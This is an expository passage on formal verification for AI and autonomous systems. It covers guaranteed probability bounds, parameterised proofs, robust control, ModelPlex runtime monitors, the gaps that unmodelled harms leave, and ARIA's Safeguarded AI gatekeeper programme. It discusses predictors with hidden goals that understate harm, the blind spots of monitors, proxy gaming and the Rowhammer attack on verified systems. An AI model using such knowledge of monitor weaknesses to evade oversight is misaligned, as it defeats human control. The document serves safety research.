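
When someone asks a question, one part of the system can propose a few possibly relevant statements. The predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them. In practice this is close to working with partial theories, but the mathematics still assumes that the class of possible models contains at least one complete, correct causal model, and that every model has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues support the first assumption by noting that a model can be any computer program, and that every known scientific model can be written as one. Essentially the same argument supports Solomonoff's prior, which no computer can compute exactly.

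Their main theorem is also about a different danger. It concerns a predictor that systematically understates harm, as one with a hidden goal might. They group all possible predictors by performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. They argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor has to make many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards them.

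The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes that come from a lack of data, such as a mistake about the cable under a balloon when the system has no data about the cable. It also doesn't establish whether the data are sufficient for the system to recognise a hazard.

The guard in this design compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it abstains, instead of considering only the risk of answering. This would help with the catch-all, because a catch-all that predicts the same harm either way would no longer be a reason to refuse. But the comparison would also hide real differences. Suppose answering has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm and abstaining has a one in a million chance. Adding a catch-all with a probability of 1% and certain harm raises these to about 1.1% and 1.0%, which nearly erases the thousandfold difference.

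### Loops that may never end

A guard also has to compute the probabilities its theories imply, which is difficult in open-universe models. The random walks described earlier converge to the right answer only in the long run. A guaranteed bound, by contrast, is a range that is certain to contain the exact answer, even if the program has infinitely many possible runs.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) explains the idea with a puzzle. Someone throws a die until a six comes up, and every throw turns out to be even. How many throws did it take on average? The answer is 1.5, because a long series of throws is likely to include an odd number. Many people treat the die as if it had only the faces 2, 4 and 6, which would make the answer 3.

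In the program for this puzzle, each throw has three possible outcomes. It is a six with probability 1/6, and the loop ends. It is odd with probability 1/2, and the program discards the run because an odd throw contradicts the evidence. It is a two or a four with probability 1/3, and the loop continues. The probability that a run is still undecided after k throws is 1/3ᵏ, which Zaiser and colleagues call the residual mass.

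Suppose one wants the probability that the very first throw was the six. After two throws, the program has ended with a six on the first throw with probability 1/6, ended on the second with probability 1/18, and discarded the run with probability 2/3. The remaining 1/9 is undecided. For the lower bound, one assumes that every undecided run will end without an odd number but counts against a six on the first throw:

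(1/6) / (1/6 + 1/18 + 1/9) = 1/2.

For the upper bound, one adds the 1/9 to the top instead and leaves it out of the bottom. That gives 5/4, which is no use because a probability can't be more than 1. But the bounds quickly improve:

| Throws followed exactly | Undecided | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 65.9% | 68.6% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 66.66% | 66.67% |

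The exact answer is two thirds. A finite calculation is enough to bound it because the runs it doesn't follow, however many there are, have a small, known total probability. Zaiser and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the exact answer if the program ends with probability 1.

The same reasoning works for the drone's patch of sky, where the number of unlisted aircraft had a Poisson distribution with mean 0.01. A verifier could examine the worlds with up to two such aircraft and treat every other world as a collision, which adds about 1.7 in 10 million to the risk. After three sweeps with one blip each, treating the unexamined worlds this way could add up to 26 in a million, because the evidence has ruled out most of the simpler worlds and might fit all the unexamined ones. Examining worlds with more aircraft lowers this figure.

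### Averages and distances

Knowing the residual mass isn't enough to bound an average, because even if only one run in a million is undecided, those runs might last a trillion throws each. To bound averages, Zaiser and colleagues look for what they call a contraction invariant, a curve that starts at least as high as the program's own distribution and shrinks by at least a fixed factor with each pass through the loop.

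For the die, the curve (2/3)ⁿ works, where n is the number of throws so far. One pass keeps a third of the probability and raises n by 1, which leaves at most half the curve. The next pass leaves at most a quarter. All passes together add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times the curve, so the average number of throws is at most 12. This bound is far above the true average of 1.5, but following the first few throws exactly can tighten it. Some programs have no such curve, for instance when the average is infinite.

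Positions and speeds can take any value in a range, so there are infinitely many possibilities even without a loop. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022), in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*, divide each range into intervals and calculate with whole intervals at once. Their hardest example is to infer where a lost walker started on a long road. He starts up to 3 kilometres from home and repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 kilometre in a random direction until he gets home. His step counter then shows 1.1 kilometres, with a typical error of 0.1 kilometres.

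The walk may have any number of steps, so beyond a chosen depth the analysis replaces the remaining steps with "some further distance between zero and infinity". This range can still be useful, because if the walker has already covered 2 kilometres, his total will be at least 2 kilometres. The counter would then be off by at least nine times its typical error, so all these continuations together have almost no weight.

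The calculation took 84 minutes and showed that Pyro, a widely used probabilistic programming system, had given a wrong answer. Zaiser and colleagues trace the error to an undocumented assumption in Pyro that every run makes the same number of random choices. An open-universe model is likely to break that assumption, since a world with more aircraft needs more random choices.

Size is the main obstacle. For a simple model with two clusters, Beutner and colleagues' tool took 39 seconds on one-dimensional data and 4 hours on two-dimensional data. The later tool by Zaiser and colleagues handles only whole numbers and has no built-in Poisson distribution. Neither tool is close to handling a model for a drone that tracks many aircraft from second to second.

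*Type-Directed Discretization of Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how to get exact answers for some programs with both continuous values and unbounded recursion. If a program only checks which interval a value falls into, the exact value doesn't matter, so the method can reduce the program to a finite number of states. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends proof certificates to questions about a whole run, such as whether the drone ever came too close to an aircraft, given what the radar recorded.

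All these bounds are about the program, and they can be correct even if the program models the world incorrectly. Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, describe a doctor treating a patient who has a 90% chance of being ill. Each dose has a 25% chance of curing the illness, and a test after each dose gives the right result 95% of the time. The doctor discharges the patient once the calculated probability of illness is no higher than some limit q. Although there may be any number of doses, Gürtler and Kaminski can prove that the probability of discharging a sick patient stays below q.

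Suppose q is 5% and the medicine doesn't work at all. The doctor still assumes a 25% cure rate, so discharges any patient who tests negative twice in a row. Every sick patient eventually gets two false negatives in a row, so the hospital discharges all its patients, and 90% of them are still sick. The proof contains no mistake, but its premise about the medicine is false.

### Any number of drones

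The third kind of certificate comes from parameterised verification, which uses logic without probabilities. It means proving that a system is safe for every number of participants, such as drones or computers on a network. Testing each number separately can't establish this, because the tests would never finish.

Suppose any number of drones share a narrow corridor that only one may use at a time. A digital token gives permission to enter. At the start, one drone has the token and the corridor is empty. There are three rules:

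1. A drone outside the corridor may enter if it has the token.
2. A drone in the corridor may leave, and it keeps the token.
3. A drone outside the corridor may pass the token to another drone.

The claim is that there are never two drones in the corridor. The usual proof uses an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true whenever a rule is applied, so it is always true.

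The claim itself isn't inductive. If drone A is in the corridor without the token while drone B waits outside with it, the claim holds because only one drone is in the corridor, but B may enter at the next step. This situation can't arise under the three rules, but the claim alone doesn't exclude it. A stronger statement does: at most one drone has the token, and any drone in the corridor has it.

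This statement is true at the start. Under rule 1, the drone that enters has the token. Under rule 2, a drone leaves and nothing else changes. Under rule 3, the drone with the token is outside, so the corridor must be empty, and afterwards still only one drone has the token. Every rule therefore preserves the statement. Two drones in the corridor would both need the token, which only one drone can have, so the claim follows. The proof does not depend on how many drones there are, so it works for any number of them.

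Finding the stronger statement is the hard part. In 1986, Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether it is safe however many participants it has. So people often supply the invariant, and a computer checks it.

The method also reduces the work when a model changes. If an engineer adds a rule that lets drones land outside the corridor, the three old checks are still valid, and the verifier only has to check the new rule. If she adds a rule that issues a second token when the first seems lost, the check on that rule fails, so she can see which rule caused the problem. This works as long as the new rule uses the old vocabulary.

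Proofs about probabilities can also cover unlimited numbers of objects, as the love-triangle example in *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* did. The paper also warns against assuming that what holds for every finite number holds for infinity. For example, one could require the average of x to be at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on. Any finite selection of these conditions can be true together, but no ordinary number satisfies them all.

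### Every number is not every kind

A guarantee that holds for every number of drones is strong, and it needs neither a prior nor data. But it applies only to objects that follow the three rules. A balloon can drift into the corridor without a token while a drone is there. The corridor then contains two aircraft, although the proof about drones is still correct.

An engineer who has thought of balloons can add a rule that they may enter at any time. The verifier will then report that the corridor isn't safe for aircraft in general. She can't cover the kinds of object she hasn't thought of by making a statement about every property. Some logics allow statements that begin "for every property P", but P stands for any way of dividing the objects in the model into those that have the property and those that don't. The rules of the corridor don't mention P, so whether an object has it makes no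 difference to what the object may do. A new kind of object is dangerous because it can do something the rules don't allow, and the proof assumes that no object can.

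## Events the grammar cannot express, and ways to cover them

The balloon in the drones' corridor breaks the model's rules, but it shows up on radar. Other events change none of the model's variables, as in the case of the pedestrian under the falling drone. A general argument shows why no proof about the drone's model can cover her.

### Two situations, one world

Anyone who uses a model has to match real situations to its possible worlds. Let h(r) be the world that represents the real situation r. For the drone, h keeps the aircraft's positions and velocities and the radar blips, and drops everything else.

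In situation r₁, the drone loses power and falls onto a pedestrian. In r₂, it falls in the same way, but the pedestrian is standing two metres further along the pavement. The aircraft and the blips are the same in both, so h(r₁) = h(r₂).

A specification defines a set of acceptable worlds, and a proof shows that the drone stays in that set. The same world represents both r₁ and r₂, so the specification must accept both situations or reject both. A better verifier can't distinguish them, because it also works only on worlds.

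*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses an exact version of this for differential dynamic logic, the logic behind the ACAS X proofs. If two states agree on every variable in a formula, the formula has the same truth value in both. A companion lemma covers change over time. If two states agree on every variable in a program, any values those variables can reach from one state can also be reached from the other.

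r₁ and r₂ still correspond to the same possible world, because none of the drone's possible worlds includes an injury. This is true however many aircraft an open-universe model allows, and however many new kinds a nonparametric prior allows.

Models that neural networks learn from data have the same limit, and what they drop is harder to see. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the system needs to choose a safe action. The game-playing system MuZero, for example, learns only what it needs for planning and doesn't reconstruct what it observes. If a robot's learned model treats "clear path" and "path with an obstacle behind the cupboard" as the same state, no list of variables would reveal the missing distinction.

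A proof can still protect the pedestrian without mentioning her if the specification forbids every world in which she could get hurt. Suppose the drone may fly only over a fenced field, and a verifier proves that it always comes down inside the fence, even without power. The model then needs the positions of the drone and the fence but no people, though someone still has to keep people out of the field. In general, a specification covers a harm if every world it accepts represents only real situations without that harm. The verifier can't check this condition because it depends on h and the real situations, which are not part of the model.

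### A type called "Thing"

One reply to the argument is to add a catch-all type, "Thing", that allows any number of Things, each with arbitrary properties. The pedestrian is then a Thing, and so is anything nobody has thought of.

If no rule links Things to the drone or the specification, they make no difference to the result. The specification could forbid contact with Things, but then the model needs a rule that limits where and when they can appear. If a Thing can appear anywhere at any moment, some possible world has one touching the drone, and every design fails.

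Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, come close to the best possible version. Their obstacle can be anything that moves continuously and no faster than some speed V. It may change direction at will, and there may be any number of obstacles. They proved that the robot never touches one while the robot is moving, provided that it accelerates only when its distance from every obstacle is greater than

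v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking power, A its maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between two of its decisions. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The last term allows for what can happen before the robot's next decision. For a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with b = 2, A = 1 and ε = 0.1 in matching units, the required distances are:

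| Fastest obstacle | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.3 m |
| Walking pace (1.5 m/s) | 3.0 m |
| Fast cyclist (10 m/s) | 12.8 m |
| No limit | No distance is enough |

The model covers children, dogs and shopping trolleys without naming any of them. But it declares an obstacle to be a kind of object that has a position on a flat plane, moves continuously and stays within a speed limit. A roof tile that drops in front of the robot violates these assumptions, because it enters the plane without having moved across it.

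The guarantee also allows the robot to stop in a doorway, where someone may run into it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a stronger property, in which the robot leaves obstacles enough room to stop. For that they had to assume more about Things, namely that obstacles have a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time.

### Bounding effects instead of naming causes

The speed limit V is useful because it restricts what an obstacle can do and leaves open what it is. Engineers who work on robust control, the design of controllers that tolerate errors in their models, treat the machine's own motion in the same way. They write

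ẋ = f(x, u, d), with d in D.

Here x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control and f the known part of the physics. The disturbance d is everything that makes the real motion differ from the known part, and D is the set of values d may take. The analysis treats d as an opponent, much as the ACAS X proofs treated the other pilot. The model is a sound over-approximation as long as the real disturbance stays in D.

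Suppose the drone is descending at 6 metres per second, and its rotors can slow it by 4 metres per second every second (4 m/s²). The engineer assumes that everything else together adds at most 1 m/s², up or down. In the worst case the drone slows by only 3 m/s², so it needs 6²/(2 × 3) = 6 metres to stop. If it always starts braking at that height or above, it doesn't hit the ground. This covers a gust, ice on the rotors and a bird landing on the drone without the engineer having to list them, as long as their combined effect stays within 1 m/s².

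Mitsch and colleagues handle slippery floors similarly, by including a factor for how much the robot's brakes may weaken. If the brakes may lose half their force, the required distance from a walking person rises from 3.0 to 5.7 metres. The proof applies equally whether the cause is oil, ice or worn tyres.

But a stronger gust voids the guarantee. If the wind pushes the drone down at 2.5 m/s², the rotors slow it by only 1.5 m/s², and it needs 12 metres to stop. A drone that starts braking at 6 metres hits the ground at about 4.2 metres per second. The engineer could have chosen a larger D, but then the drone would have to fly higher or more slowly all the time. If D allowed pushes of 4 m/s² or more, no height would guarantee that the drone could stop.

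Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tried to get a tighter bound from flight data, using a statistical method that estimates the disturbance at each state and its uncertainty. A small drone practised vertical flight near the ground, with a safety controller that would take over at the edge of the safe region. They then switched on a fan, which produced a disturbance the drone had not encountered before. With the safety controller alone, the drone could hit the ground. When the software also compared the measured disturbance with the bound, it detected the mismatch and kept the drone out of the uncertain region.

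They also worked out how long a bound that holds now will go on holding. If the disturbance is inside the bound by some margin, and both depend only on the drone's position, the time is at least

margin / (change per metre × speed).

With a margin of 0.5 m/s², a combined change of at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, and a speed of 10 m/s, the drone has at least half a second before the margin could run out. This also assumes a limit on how abruptly the wind changes from place to place, which may not hold at the edge of a fan's airstream or the corner of a building.

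After a change in the wind, the computer can calculate a new safe region. In a simulation reported in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), this took 3.3 minutes on average for a drone with a ten-variable model. The drone stayed in a smaller region during the calculation. Adding a variable would have required a new model as well as a new calculation.

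A bound on disturbances to a drone can hold even when the event that causes the disturbance harms someone. Suppose a strap breaks and the drone drops a parcel that was a twentieth of its total weight. The lighter drone accelerates upwards at about 0.5 m/s², which is well within the bound. The bound therefore covers the broken strap, and the drone flies on safely, but the parcel may land on a pedestrian.

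### Models close to physics

Another approach is to choose a vocabulary that leaves out as little as possible. For example, a description of every atom on the street would differ depending on whether a pedestrian gets hit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A level 4 model is a formally verified "sound abstraction" of the fundamental laws of physics. An abstraction is sound if, whenever physics can take one state to another, the model allows the change from its description of the first state to its description of the second.

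This requirement covers what the model allows to happen, but doesn't guarantee that the model keeps every difference that matters. A model that tracks only the drone's height could be a sound abstraction of physics and still fail to distinguish the hit from the miss. That is why Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, and why the specification must mention people.

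At level 5 there is no world model, and the specification has to hold in all possible worlds. This works for properties of a system's own output, such as "the software never commands a speed above 5 metres per second", but not for "the drone never injures anyone", because for any command there is a possible world in which that command leads to an injury. Even a proof about every world model assumes a fixed set of states.

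Dalrymple and colleagues also use physics to answer the objection that such models are infeasible. Physicists' best theories seem to be completely accurate in some domains, and the gaps in them, such as quantum gravity, don't appear to matter for today's AI. The specification can also require the system to stay in the domains where the theories hold. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that the computations would be immense. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 25 billion billion molecules, so no verifier will track each one. The researchers suggest building models in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. A system could also combine strict models of its hardware with looser ones of human behaviour.

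Another reply is that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as they do in the most worrying scenarios. But a plan can succeed with a model that predicts only what the plan depends on, as MuZero's does. A burglar needs to know when the house is empty, but not whether the cat will get out through the broken window. The model that makes an AI dangerous may therefore be too narrow for proving that the AI is safe, and people may not be able to interpret the model.

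### From atoms to harm

Physics alone wouldn't settle whether the drone is safe, even with unlimited computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a molecule that may be toxic. Its toxicity depends on what human cells are like, which we have to learn from observation because we can't deduce it from the laws of physics. Similarly, the laws of motion don't determine whether anyone is standing under the drone.

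The specification also has to identify which physical states are harmful, and "harm" isn't a term in physics. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition using a causal model with an outcome variable, a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility for what would be normal in the circumstances. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

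Suppose the pedestrian's default is 0.9. The drone's descent breaks her arm, which leaves her at 0.4, and a descent over the river would have left her at 0.9. The descent therefore caused harm. If the default were 0.3, the descent would not have caused harm, even with the same broken arm. Someone has to choose these numbers, since none of them comes from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that putting it into a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

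They also consider writing the specification in logic and using neural networks to connect human concepts to physical states. For example, a network might label certain arrangements of matter as "injury". The proof would then cover whatever the network labels as an injury and would be no more reliable than the labels.

In practice, engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with harm, such as the drone's 150-metre separation. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may stop tracking harm once a system optimises against it. A search for the fastest route that stays at least 150 metres from every aircraft might well select one that runs low over a crowded street, where there are no aircraft. The model doesn't penalise a harm it leaves out, so if avoiding that harm takes longer, the search will favour routes that cause it.

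### Checking the model in flight

If nobody can be sure in advance that a model fits, software can at least check the fit during operation. The Fisac team's drone checked one disturbance bound this way. ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, automatically derives such checks from a verified model and proves them correct.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow, and at most ε seconds pass before it can choose again. If the maximum level is m and the current level is x, it may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε litres per second. If the tank holds 10 litres, contains 6, and ε is 5 seconds, the limit is 0.8 litres per second.

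It would be too late to sound an alarm when the tank overflows, so ModelPlex produces three monitors that act earlier:

| Monitor | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Does the model allow this command? | It blocks a flow of 0.9 |
| Model monitor | Can the model explain the last change? | After 4 seconds at a flow of 0.5, the tank should contain 8 litres. A reading of 7.2 suggests a leak |
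| Prediction monitor | Could a small deviation make the next state unsafe? | If the flow may be off by 0.1, a command of 0.8 could bring the tank to 10.5 litres, so the monitor blocks it |

When a check fails, a fallback action takes over. In practice, the model monitor also has to tolerate some deviation caused by effects the model leaves out, such as small disturbances in the pipes.

The theorem prover does the difficult work beforehand, reducing the statement that at least one run of the model leads from the previous state to the current one to simple arithmetic on sensor readings. An older design called Simplex also switches to a trusted controller when necessary, but ModelPlex derives its monitors with proofs and checks the physical part of the model as well as the controller (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially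 Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors give an incomplete picture. The monitors can also help developers correct the model or the software before deployment. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), they flag moments when simulated cars depart from a formal model of safe driving.

A monitor of this kind would detect the aircraft in a tightening spiral, because neither of the drone's laws of motion can produce that track. Unlike a catch-all hypothesis, the monitor doesn't need a likelihood for "something else". It only has to show that the model can't explain what happened.

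### What a monitor misses

A monitor can detect fewer departures from a model that allows more events. The drone's model permits false alarms, so it can account for any number of blips from the balloon, and a check that tests only whether an explanation exists will never fail. The monitor would have to use probabilities and react when false alarms alone would be too unlikely to produce the blips. Widening the disturbance bound D similarly makes the proof apply to more situations but leaves the monitor fewer departures to detect.

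Timing is another weakness. The model monitor checks the last step, and by then the system may already be unsafe. The prediction monitor looks ahead, but it assumes a limit on how far reality can stray from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that guarantees are impossible without such a limit.

Neither the proof nor the monitor covers the pedestrian, because the model has no variable for her. ModelPlex samples the variables that the model changes and compares their values before and after each step. Its check is a formula in those variables, so by a lemma in the ModelPlex paper, the result is the same whether or not the drone hits her.

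A fallback can make things worse. Mitsch and Platzer's fallback is an action that the verifier has proved safe in the model. For a drone, that might be an immediate landing, which is safe in a model without pedestrians but could injure someone in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, so for self-driving cars they suggest a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings, which may still work when the main model fails. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This gives people regular chances to add what the model lacks, if someone has noticed it.

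*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that, for robots that learn their own models, the verifier should track how well the model fits each part of the environment. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This is sensible because it treats a lack of data as a reason for doubt. It works for places that are new to the robot, but it would miss a new danger in a familiar corridor if the danger left no trace in the robot's data.

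### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project to build these methods for AI is the Safeguarded AI programme. The UK government's research funding body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has given it £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to have AI systems work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only what it could verify. Another aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

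ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects. Together they are meant to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates, and can soundly over-approximate many kinds of application. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wants these languages to drop the usual assumptions that a model's states are finite in number, discrete or describable with finitely many variables.

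They should also accommodate both Bayesian uncertainty, which a single probability expresses, and Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which calls for a range of probabilities because nobody can justify a single figure. But a model without a variable for injuries cannot give a range of probabilities for them. Even if a language can express any model, its users must still decide what to include in each one.

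Ammann recognises that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and edge cases, and run-time monitors that compare observations with the model. The search for hidden assumptions is the part most relevant to the pedestrian, because it might lead somebody to ask who is standing under the drone.

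The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's tools, but he now expected ordinary models to acquire many of those abilities anyway, so ARIA cancelled that part and moved the money to the tools. According to Ammann, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

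Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which are now often connected over the internet. An American military research programme provided a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

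The closure argument is much less of an obstacle for software than for a drone over a city, because engineers designed every state that a program can be in, and "no packet gets through without permission" is about packets, which the model already contains. But software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In a well-known attack, Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in the next row flip. The program's model contains the bits but not the electric charge that stores them, so in the model a bit changes only when a program writes to it.
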